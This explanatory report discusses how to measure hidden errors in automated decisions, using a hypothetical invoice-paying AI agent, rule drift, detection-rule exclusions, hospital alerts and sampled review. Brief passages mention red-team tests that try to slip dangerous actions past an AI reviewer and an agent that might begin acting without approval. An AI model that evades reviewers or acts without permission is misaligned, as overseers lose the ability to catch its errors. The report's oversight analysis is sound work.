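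Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

### Why reviewed cases cannot stand for the rest

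These traces help explain why the rate fell, but we can't tell from them how many of the unchecked cases are wrong. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, where an earlier decision determines which cases have known outcomes. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. The released defendants are the ones judges thought safe, so their record is a poor guide to what the others would have done.

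D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. But when an officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company couldn't reliably infer the missing outcomes from similar applicants who received loans, because the officers may have relied on impressions that nobody recorded.

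Without further assumptions, the uncertainty about how many errors were missed is as large as the number of cases that weren't escalated. If the invoice company escalates 7 of 10,000 invoices, its reviewers' records are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 9,993 bad payments among the rest.

Unlike a loan that nobody made, though, a paid invoice still exists and can be checked. The company's position is therefore more like a problem in medicine that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls verification bias. If only patients selected by doctors get a definitive test, the results can misrepresent the accuracy of a cheaper test. Doctors could avoid this by also giving the definitive test to some of the other patients, and the company could likewise review a random sample of auto-resolved invoices.

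Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, is much like the invoice example, but far larger. Its contractors processed over 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme. Automated checks screen the claims, for example to stop a bill for trimming 13 toenails, and people review only a small number.

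Reviewed claims can differ greatly from the rest. The US Government Accountability Office's *Improper Payments* reported that contractors reviewed only 0.5% of home health care claims before payment in fiscal year 2007. They concentrated on providers with unusual billing and fully or partly denied over 40% of the claims they reviewed. These figures don't show that 40% of all home health claims were bad or that the unreviewed 99.5% were fine.

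Medicare estimates its overall rate of improper payments by reviewing a random sample of claims, about 37,500 in 2025. MedPAC reports that the resulting rate was 6.6% and that missing or insufficient paperwork accounted for 68% of the improper payments. The estimate covers many kinds of care, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the 40% figure was for home health in 2007.

### Two companies with the same dashboard

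Two hypothetical versions of the invoice company, A and B, differ in only one rule. In both, about 900 invoices a month come from suppliers who have agreed to give a discount, and 198 of these omit it. Company A's rule is to check the contract and deduct the discount before paying, while company B's is to pay the amount invoiced. Each company also pays two bad invoices a month for other reasons.

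| Monthly figure | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices settled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Invoices escalated | 7 | 7 |
| Escalation rate | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Reviewers' decisions | 5 approved, 2 rejected | 5 approved, 2 rejected |
| Average wait for a decision | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Rules in force | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Complaints from suppliers | 4 | 4 |
| **Not on the dashboard:** bad invoices paid without review | 2 | 200 |

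The seven escalated invoices are the ones no rule covers, so the faulty discount rule has no effect on them. Company B's reviewers are as careful as Company A's, and the suppliers Company B overpays have little reason to complain.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI monitors its AI reviewer in use by tracking the escalation rate, approvals and rejections, delays, users' overrides and the commands that most often need review. These figures about reviewed cases help find bottlenecks, but they would be the same for A and B. OpenAI also runs separate tests in which people and AI models try to get dangerous actions past the reviewer.

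The EDPS checklist suggests measuring the error detection rate, but a company can calculate this rate from its escalations only for the invoices its reviewers saw. If the two rejected invoices were the only bad ones among the seven, reviewers at both companies caught every error they saw. Of all the bad invoices, however, Company A's reviewers caught 2 of 4 and Company B's caught 2 of 202.

### Indicators worth tracking

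Some ordinary records are more informative than the escalation rate, especially about why it is falling.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalations by reason | Which kinds of case have stopped reaching people, and whether they stopped after a new rule or a new model | Whether the agent now settles those cases correctly |
| Share of cases settled by each rule | Which rules have become broader, and where one mistake would affect the most cases | Whether a heavily used rule is wrong |
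| Age of rules | Which approvals nobody has reconsidered for a long time | Whether an old rule is out of date, or a new one was wrong from the start |
| Complaints and reversals from outside | Errors that everyone inside the company missed | Errors that benefit the other party or that nobody notices |
| Time since a reviewer last overruled the system | Whether reviewers still disagree with it | Whether the system was right, the reviewers were inattentive, or too few cases arrived |

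The reason for each escalation is worth recording because escalations serve different purposes. When Anthropic had Claude sort the times Claude Code stopped itself, 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. Fewer stops to offer choices might just mean that instructions had become clearer, while fewer stops for approval could mean that the agent had begun to act without permission. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also recommends logging every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons.

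The time since the last override is hard to interpret without the number of cases reviewed. Suppose the invoice company's reviewers disagree with the agent's proposed decision on one escalated invoice in twenty. In the first month, with 642 escalations, they would overrule it about 32 times, or more than once each working day. At four escalations a month, they would overrule it about once every five months. Reviewers who were just as careful as before would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of going a given five months without an override.

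*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate of overrides is not necessarily good either, and recommends reading some of the cases as well as counting them. It also warns that a low number of complaints is not necessarily a good sign, since people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. For example, a small supplier that depends on the invoice company for most of its income may accept an underpayment without complaining.

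All five indicators could still be the same at Companies A and B. Their discount rules may be equally old and each settle 900 invoices. A supplier who returned an overpayment would give Company B a clue, but someone has to check auto-resolved invoices to find out how many payments are wrong.

That person also has to know what to compare. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that an audit of past records works only if its procedure can identify what went wrong. An auditor who compared Company B's payments with the invoices would find that they matched exactly, because the missing discounts appear only in the contracts. A second auditor might catch something the first overlooked, but neither would find the missing discounts without reading the contracts.

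## Finding rules that no longer fit the world

Company B's discount rule was wrong from the day a reviewer approved it. A rule can also start out right and become wrong without anyone editing it, when prices, laws or suppliers change. *Drift* is a growing mismatch between a rule and the circumstances or aims behind it.

Political scientists have studied drift in laws. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) defines drift as a change in how policies work or what they achieve "without significant changes in those policies' structure". Hacker looked at American social programmes since the 1970s and argued that they were protecting people less, because jobs and families had become less secure while the programmes stayed much the same. Other scholars had considered the welfare state stable because most of the programmes had survived attempts to cut them back.

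When a law sets the minimum wage at a fixed sum, for example, inflation reduces what that wage can buy every year, though the text of the law stays the same. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) describes such changes as gradual and relatively hidden. It notes that lawmakers try to prevent them with provisions that update automatically, for instance by linking a sum to inflation. The invoice company could likewise link its $150 freight ceiling to a carrier's price list.

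### Five kinds of drift

| What changes | Example at the invoice company | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | A rule pays van repairs under $500. The vans are now ten years old, and some are no longer worth repairing. | The manager of the vans |
| The meaning of a term or code | A rule pays all bills with cost code 40, which meant training. New accounting software uses 40 for travel. | Whoever set up the software |
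| The stakes | A rule accepts work gloves without a safety certificate. Gardeners used to wear them, and now laboratory staff do. | The laboratory manager |
| People's behaviour | Suppliers learn that the agent pays freight charges up to $150, and many begin to charge $145. | Buyers who compare suppliers' prices |
| The organisation's aims | A rule pays every invoice on arrival, to please suppliers. The company now wants to hold on to its cash. | The finance director |

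In all five examples, the agent keeps settling invoices as before, and the person who knows about the change works outside the accounts department.

Hacker describes how companies adapted to a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits. The law exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at first, but companies then rushed to set up such plans, partly to escape regulation. To keep the exemption, they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which their lobbying strength made fairly easy. Drift can therefore last because somebody benefits from it. Similarly, the suppliers who charge $145 for freight are unlikely to ask the company to reconsider its rule.

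When an organisation's aims change, staff can sometimes apply an old rule in a new way. Hacker calls this "conversion", a term from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, and distinguishes it from drift. A clerk who hears that the company wants to hold on to its cash may start paying later without waiting for a new rule. AI agents seem more likely to apply the rule as written. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file for agents specified one convention and the existing code used another. This mismatch happens when a team changes its methods and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

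Xu and Wu then added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code in such conflicts and to report each one. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The invoice company should copy only the instruction to report conflicts. Suppliers write the invoices, whereas the company's own programmers write its code, so an agent that let an invoice override a rule would be easy to cheat.

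Agents' reports will not reveal every outdated rule. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes experiments in which agents acted on an outdated instruction in 133 of 244 runs. They mentioned the instruction file before acting in only 2 of those 133 runs.

### Nine years of exclusions

Computer security provides evidence on how seldom people revisit old decisions. A *detection rule* describes signs of a possible attack, and software alerts an analyst when activity on a computer matches it. Many alerts are false alarms. If a backup program keeps causing them, the rule's maintainer can add an *exclusion* so that the program no longer triggers an alert. As with the invoice company's rules, a person judges a few cases and similar ones then stop reaching anyone.

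In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced exclusions through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules to which practitioners from many organisations contribute. They studied 8,234 revisions to the 2,355 rules whose logic had changed at least once. A program counted each rule's exclusions, the entries inside them, and the conditions defining what the rule looks for, before and after each revision. A revision counted as adding an exclusion if the number of exclusions or entries rose and the number of conditions did not. The requirement about conditions left out revisions that extended a rule to new activity and added an exclusion to keep the extension usable.

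Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. In 31% of the additions, they only added an entry to an existing list, a change that comparing the rules' structure would miss. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended the period narrower and 37 wider. The collection's growth doesn't explain this, since the average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 to about 0.57.

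The next step was to measure how long exclusions last. An earlier study of the same collection by Long and Evans, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), had found that when maintainers reversed a revision, they typically did so within days, with a median of 114.5 hours. But that figure leaves out every revision that nobody reversed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which also takes account of exclusions still in force. Suppose that nᵢ exclusions are in force and under observation just before they reach age tᵢ, and that maintainers remove dᵢ of them at that age. The estimated share that lasts beyond age t is the product, over all removal ages up to t, of the shares that survived each one:

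S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

An exclusion that is only a month old when the study ends counts towards n for that month and then drops out, so the method doesn't assume it will last.

By this estimate, 96.6% of exclusions were still in force after a month, 89.9% after a year and 86.7% after three years. Maintainers removed 203 of the 1,584 exclusions whose duration could be measured, and 76% of those removals came within the first year. Even these removal figures may overstate how often people reconsider. In one rule with 27 exclusions, three had disappeared only because maintainers had rewritten them in a slightly different form.

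Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also tested whether maintainers pay more attention where a mistake would matter more. Seventy-one exclusions were on the only rule in the collection for a particular method of attack. Maintainers had removed 8 of them (11%), compared with 175 of the 1,268 exclusions (14%) where other rules covered the same method. How long exclusions lasted did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.49). With only eight removals in the smaller group, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that maintainers revisited these exclusions sooner.

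To validate the program, one person labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments, and could not decide on 27. The rater reached a decision on 58 of the revisions that the program had counted as additions, and agreed with the program on 48 of them (83%). The program found an estimated 91% of all real additions. A second rater might have judged some revisions differently. As a separate check, the maintainers mentioned false alarms or something similar in their comments on 31% of the additions that could be matched to a comment, but on only 3% of revisions that neither added nor withdrew an exclusion.

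Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied SigmaHQ, a shared collection, and did not observe any company using it. One exclusion covers a whole folder of programs, with a request in a comment that users of the rule replace the folder with the specific programs they have. That exclusion has been in the shared version for three and a half years, but some companies may have narrowed it in their own copies. Many old exclusions may be correct, but the researchers could not tell which were wrong, because that depends on the computers where the rule runs.

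They propose an explanation for why exclusions persist, but did not measure it. People review a detection rule when it produces an alert, and an exclusion prevents some of the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. This would explain why removals come early, while the person who added the exclusion still remembers it, and why having no backup makes no visible difference.

Other explanations fit the data too. Maintainers may remove the bad exclusions early and leave mostly good ones. Or someone may be responsible for adding exclusions when false alarms arrive, but nobody for removing them. Instruction files for AI agents also accumulate old material. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a study of 1,867 software projects, found that the older an instruction was, the less likely programmers were to delete it. Coding style instructions don't suppress alerts, so old rules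 can pile up without the proposed mechanism.

At the invoice company, however, the mechanism is part of the design, since no invoice that a rule settles ever reaches a reviewer.

### A hospital alert that faded away

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the alert failed after the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099 in November 2009. Nobody updated the alert, so it still looked for 40.

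The failure was hard to see. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to show the alert to others and found that it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

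Wright and colleagues estimated from the trend before and after the failure that the system should have produced 33,293 alerts in that period. It produced 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because one patient could cause several alerts.

The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. One that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped completely for much of 2009 to 2011. Someone had apparently added conditions on sex and smoking by mistake and left them blank, so no child could meet them. Staff were supposed to record every change in a log, but the last entry for this alert was from 2006. There was also an automatic log, but it was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

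By contrast, users quickly reported two faults that produced too many alerts. One made the system recommend mammograms for a healthy two-month-old boy. Wright and colleagues also surveyed a non-representative sample of 29 hospital technology chiefs. Twenty-seven had experienced a fault in such a system, and 24 had learned of faults from users, but only nine had found any through ongoing testing. Relying on users works poorly when a fault stops alerts from appearing.

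With most of the invoice company's rules, a reviewer would notice an outdated code. If a rule pays invoices with code 40 and the code becomes 7099, the rule no longer matches and the invoices go to a reviewer. But the company may also have rules that *stop* payments, such as one that holds invoices from suppliers under investigation. If a code in that rule goes out of date, the agent may pay the invoices under another rule. Rules that trigger human review or block an action therefore need regular tests with a case that should trigger them.

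### A new tax at the invoice company

One of the company's ten common types of invoice comes from self-employed couriers, who send 900 a month, averaging $400 each. The agent follows a rule to pay each invoice in full once the delivery is on record. At the start of the seventh month, a new law requires companies to withhold 10% of such payments and send it to the tax office. The invoices look the same as before, so they still match the rule and the agent still pays them in full.

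All 900 monthly payments, 9% of everything the agent settles, are now wrong by an average of $40. Yet escalations keep falling just as they would have without the new law. In the simple model of the invoice company, reviewers can expect between one and two escalations in the seventh month, down from about four in the sixth, and none from a courier. The couriers are unlikely to complain. After six months, the agent has misjudged 5,400 invoices, and the company owes the tax office $216,000 before any penalty.

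If the law had also required couriers to add a new line to their invoices, the rule might have stopped matching. The first new invoice would then have gone to a reviewer, who could have looked into the change. The escalation rate can change when cases look different to the agent, but here only the correct decision has changed.

The reviewer who approved the rule made no mistake, and the finance director may well have read about the new law, but the company had no way to connect the law to the rule. If the approval record had included the assumption "no tax to withhold from couriers", a search for "withhold" would have found it. Wright and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hospitals, using tools that show which rules depend on a code when someone changes it.

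### How to look for outdated rules

Some searches should follow a known change, such as a new law, a merger, a price rise or an update to the accounting software. The person responsible for the change can list what changed, and the accounts department can search for rules that depend on it. This will miss changes that nobody thought to report, so the company also needs to review rules when no change has been reported. Giving each rule an expiry date can force that review, but someone still has to decide which of a thousand rules deserve the most care.

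One way to rank them is by how much money drift is likely to be costing. Let v be the number of invoices a rule settles each month, c the typical cost of an error, and b the share of errors that some other check would catch and correct. If h is the chance that a rule becomes outdated in any given month, the chance that this has happened in the t months since its last review is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. The expected monthly loss is then

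v × c × (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ)

With h at 1%, four rules might compare as follows:

| Rule | Invoices a month | Cost of an error | Errors caught elsewhere | Months since review | Expected monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine repairs | 1 | $20,000 | 0% | 24 | $4,290 |
| Courier invoices | 900 | $40 | 0% | 12 | $4,090 |
| Electricity bills | 900 | $100 | 90% | 12 | $1,020 |
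| Office paper | 1 | $20 | 0% | 24 | $4 |

Rules that depend on tax law or market prices should have a higher h than the rest. The inputs are guesses, but the ranking is still useful because even large errors would not close the gap between $4 and $4,000. The machine repairs rank first although they arrive only once a month, so sorting by volume alone would have missed them. Volume is still a good place to start at this company, because the ten most common rules settle 90% of invoices and one person could check those rules in a day or two. Where money is a poor measure of harm, as with the laboratory gloves, the company should put the rule near the top regardless of the formula.

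Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a similar shortcut for detection rules. Software can determine from an exclusion's text how broad it is and how much protection it leaves. Sorting 5,336 entries by these two properties identified 657 for maintainers to examine first.

For the rules at the top of the list, the next step is to compare recent invoices with the ones the reviewer saw when approving the rule. If the share of freight charges between $140 and $150 has risen from 2% to 20%, suppliers have probably adapted to the ceiling. New suppliers, larger amounts and unfamiliar codes are also worth investigating. A graph of how many invoices each rule settles per month would show if a rule suddenly stopped working, as it did with the lead-test alert. A slow decline, like that of the amiodarone rule, is easier to find by comparing the rule with an independent count, such as the number of patients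 for whom the pharmacy dispenses the drug.

AI models can help search for contradictions between rules and other documents. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), using a personal collection of notes and rules that AI agents edited every day. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found on average about half of the 47 statements known to be out of date, and three audits together found 30. At least 93% of its findings were correct, so following them up would waste little time. But an audit that finds no problem with a rule is weak evidence that the rule is still right. Nine audits by three models together found 30 of the 37 outdated statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that could be recognised only from the change history. The test used one person's files, and an earlier AI audit had helped identify the 47 statements, which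 probably made them easier for AI to find.

Neither method would necessarily catch the courier rule. The invoices haven't changed, and no company document contradicts the rule unless someone has added the new law to the files. A reviewer who did not approve the rule could catch it by deciding some old invoices as if they had just arrived, using the current contracts and tax guidance, without seeing the rule or what the agent did. These invoices should include the one that led to the rule and a few recently settled under it.

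The pattern of disagreements suggests what went wrong:

| Original invoice | Recent invoices | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same decision as before | Same decision as the agent | The rule still works for these cases |
| Same decision as before | Different decision | The inputs have changed, or the rule was always too broad |
| Different decision | Different decision | The law, the stakes or the company's aims have changed, or the first decision was wrong |

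A single invoice is enough to show that the courier rule no longer works, because the rule is now wrong about all of them. Detecting a rule that fails only occasionally takes more cases, preferably including a random sample. A disagreement may also reflect personal judgement, so the fresh reviewer and the rule's owner should discuss it before anyone changes the rule.

Some old rules are unnecessary rather than wrong, particularly those that correct a mistake an earlier AI model used to make. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on a newer model, three times with each fix and three times without it. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of them it avoided the old mistake even without the fix. Only one of those three really tested whether a written rule was still needed, so the result doesn't justify deleting rules in bulk. All 30 runs together took ten minutes and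 cost about $3.55, so the company could record which model each corrective rule was written for and repeat such a test when it changes models.

When the company finds an outdated rule, it also has to correct the cases the rule has already settled. For the couriers, that means finding every payment since the law took effect. If the payment records include the version number of the rule set, this is a simple search. Without those numbers, the company might have to restore old backups, as the hospital did.

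## Sampling the cases that were never escalated

Companies A and B have identical dashboards, but anyone who checked 300 random invoices at each could probably tell them apart. Company B pays 200 bad invoices a month out of about 10,000, so its sample would include about six of them. Company A pays only two, and its sample would usually include neither. In *sampled review*, a person examines auto-resolved cases picked at random rather than cases that were flagged. It is the most direct way to estimate how often a system is wrong on cases that people don't otherwise review.

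### How to run a sampled review

At the end of each week or month, the company lists every invoice that the agent settled without a person, and software picks some at random. Neither the agent nor the people who approved the rules should know in advance which invoices will be picked. The list should include invoices that the agent refused to pay and any that an AI reviewer approved, because an invoice missing from the list can't be sampled. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) similarly requires Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, to report how often physicians agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals.

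The reviewer then decides each invoice from the documents alone, as in a check for outdated rules. The screen hides the agent's decision so that the reviewer has to open the contract to work out the amount. If the reviewer could see that the agent paid $540, they might only check that $540 looks reasonable.

For each invoice, the reviewer records the correct amount, the reason and the supporting documents. The company should decide beforehand what counts as an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how errors are counted in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. In the 2024 fiscal year, auditors ignored differences of up to $56. Larger overpayments and underpayments both add to the error rate instead of canceling each other out.

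Some invoices will be hard to decide, perhaps because the contract is missing. The reviewer should record these as undecided instead of replacing them with easier ones, since invoices with missing paperwork may also be more likely to have been paid wrongly. Leaving out cases after the sample is drawn can noticeably change the result. The public SNAP data omit households found ineligible, and the error rates that Chohlas-Wood calculated from those data were lower than the official rates in 52 of 53 jurisdictions.

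Software compares the reviewer's amount with the agent's and sends each disagreement to the rule's owner. The owner and the reviewer work out whether the agent was wrong, the reviewer was wrong, or the contract allows both answers. This conversation matters most when the agent's errors are rare. Suppose Company A's reviewers wrongly dispute one good invoice in a hundred. Each sample of 300 would then produce about three false alarms, while a real error by the agent would turn up about once every 17 months.

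If the agent was wrong, the owner corrects the rule and searches for other invoices with the same problem. Finding one missing discount in Company B's sample could lead the owner to the other 197 that month. The error still counts towards that month's estimate, even if the company has already recovered the money.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of all auto-resolved invoices is bad. The chance that n random invoices include no bad ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewers find no errors, the usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

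(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 contains no bad invoices, the upper bound is 1%, or 100 bad invoices a month. The true number may be zero, but the company can't use the sample to rule out a figure just below 100.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only a share s, the chance that a random invoice leads to a recorded error falls from p to s × p, and the bound rises to 3/(s × n). If they catch half of the errors, the bound doubles to 2%, or 200 bad invoices a month, which is how many Company B pays. Company B's reviewers would then find no errors in their sample in about one month out of twenty. People can miss errors just because errors are rare, so a catch rate of one half is plausible.

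The same reasoning gives the bound when the sample contains errors. The bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain that few errors or fewer only 5% of the time.

| Errors found in 300 invoices | Estimated bad invoices a month | 95% upper bound | Upper bound if reviewers catch half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 33 | 160 | 320 |
| 2 | 67 | 210 | 420 |
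| 6 | 200 | 390 | 780 |

The estimates in the second column assume that reviewers catch everything, and they would also double if reviewers caught half.

A sample of 300 invoices can easily miss a small number of errors. If 20 of the 10,000 invoices are bad, the chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. The company would need to check roughly 1,500 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

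The invoice company could reach 1,500 invoices by combining five monthly samples, but only by making the risky assumption that the error rate stays the same. Suppose the first six samples, 1,800 invoices in total, contain no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3/1,800, or about 17 bad invoices a month. In the seventh month, a new tax law makes all 900 courier payments wrong. The earlier samples could not have predicted this, but the seventh month's sample would include about 27 courier invoices. A reviewer who knew about the law would probably spot the problem on the first day, but one without the current tax guidance would probably agree with the agent all 27 times.

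### Sampling some groups more heavily

A simple random sample of 300 contains about 270 invoices of the ten common types and only 30 of the thousand rare types. If the company worries more about the rare types, it can use *stratified sampling*, dividing the cases into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. It has to define the groups by something it knows before the review, such as the type of invoice, its amount or the age of the rule.

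Suppose the company checks 150 invoices from each group and finds one error among the common types and six among the rare ones. The sample's error rate of 2.3% (seven errors in 300 invoices) is too high an estimate for all the invoices, because the rare types make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total.

To correct for this, the company weights each error by the inverse of its invoice's chance of being sampled. A common invoice had a chance of 150 in 9,000, or 1 in 60, so an error in one counts as 60 bad invoices. A rare invoice had a chance of 150 in 1,000, so an error in one counts as about 6.7.

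| | Common types | Rare types | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices settled | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Invoices checked | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Errors found | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Weight of each error | 60 | 6.7 | |
| Estimated bad invoices | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 100 bad invoices, an error rate of 1%. This method works for any sample in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A bad invoice with probability π of being selected counts as 1/π if it is selected and 0 if it is not, so on average it counts as π × 1/π = 1. To estimate the money lost, the company can multiply each weight by the dollar amount of the error.

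Checking more invoices of rare types leaves fewer checks for common types, and the estimate for common types now depends on a single error. If the reviewers had found two, the estimated total would have been 160. Even if they had found no errors among the 150 common invoices, the bound for that group would be 2%, or 180 bad invoices. If the company had checked 270 common invoices and found no errors, the bound would be 100.

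Stratifying also helps when the company tests the reviewers instead of the rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example where routine items, borderline items and defects occur in the ratio 950 to 30 to 20. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two defects, so a reviewer who misses one appears to miss half. Taking 40 of each kind gives a much steadier estimate of the miss rate, though the company again has to weight the results before they describe ordinary work. The invoice company can run this test only with old cases whose correct answers it knows.

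### Random and targeted samples

A company that wants to find as many errors as possible would check invoices with known warning signs, such as a new supplier, an unusually large amount or a recent change of bank details. This *targeted review* usually finds more errors per hour than choosing invoices at random. Chohlas-Wood's study of SNAP compares several ways of targeting reviews.

From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. One way to lower the rate is for experienced staff to check cases before the first payment, but they don't have time to check everything. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to direct their work:

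- **AI only:** A language model compares the documents in each file and flags specific discrepancies. Staff check only the flags.
- **Risk only:** A statistical model ranks households by how likely an error is. Staff search the riskiest files without being told where to look.
- **Combined:** Staff check the AI's flags, starting with the riskiest households, and then search files that have no flags.

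Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI-only review brought 19 below that threshold, risk-only review 25 and combined review 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-only and combined review succeeded, risk-only review typically took about seven times as much staff time. People still made the final decision under all three methods, so "AI-only" describes how they chose what to check.

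These results come from a simulation in which no AI model read any case files. Chohlas-Wood took errors from real records and assumed that the AI would flag 80% of those it could detect, and that one flag in five would be false. The simulation also assumed that checking a flag took five minutes and fixed a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag took ten minutes and worked half the time. Much of the cost advantage follows from these assumptions, although combined review remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them. The result for AI-only review was less stable, ranging from 14 to 27 jurisdictions depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

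The main assumption was that the AI could not detect income a household never reported, because nothing in the file would mention it. In Massachusetts, AI-only review ran out of detectable errors while the state was still above 6%. Combined review did better because staff also searched files without flags. But they did not search the flagged files for anything else, which is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold.

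Researchers know about the unreported income because every month each state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits. Auditors re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. Chohlas-Wood used the results to train the risk model and to create the simulated AI flags, so even the targeted methods in the study depend on random review. A risk model that learned only from escalated cases would have the selective-labels problem.

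Targeting alone can miss errors like those at Company B. The 198 invoices without a discount come from established suppliers, for ordinary amounts, with the usual bank details, so a tool that looks for new suppliers and changed accounts would flag none of them. A random sample can include some of them even if nobody thought to check for missing discounts. At Company A, however, a random sample of 300 would include one of the two bad invoices in only about 6% of months. If those invoices have recognisable warning signs, targeting is far more likely to find them.

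It therefore makes sense to check both the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, and to keep the results separate. Suppose a company checks all 100 invoices that a tool has flagged and finds 30 bad ones. It also checks a random 200 of the remaining 9,900 and finds one. Each flagged invoice has a weight of 1 because the company checked them all. Each invoice in the random sample has a weight of 9,900/200, or 49.5, because it represents that many unflagged invoices. The estimated total is 30 + 49.5, or about 80 bad invoices, which is an error rate of 0.8%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 31 out of 300, or about 10%.

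### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review has three stages, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details from the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample of cases, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

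*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that physicians will review a sample of prescriptions every week, while ABC News reports a 10% sample each month. Both could be right if physicians review a tenth of the prescriptions in weekly batches.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. Even if physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 90%. If none of the first 600 patients has a serious adverse event, the 3/n bound on the rate of such events is 0.5%, or one patient in 200. Serious harm from acne creams is probably much rarer than that, but the same result would be weak evidence that an AI could safely prescribe a riskier drug.

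The agreement rate may also make the AI look better than it is. The physicians in the first stage approve a prescription that the AI has already written, so they presumably see its decision before making their own. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. The state will receive monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), grants relief from some regulations and expressly does not endorse the technology.

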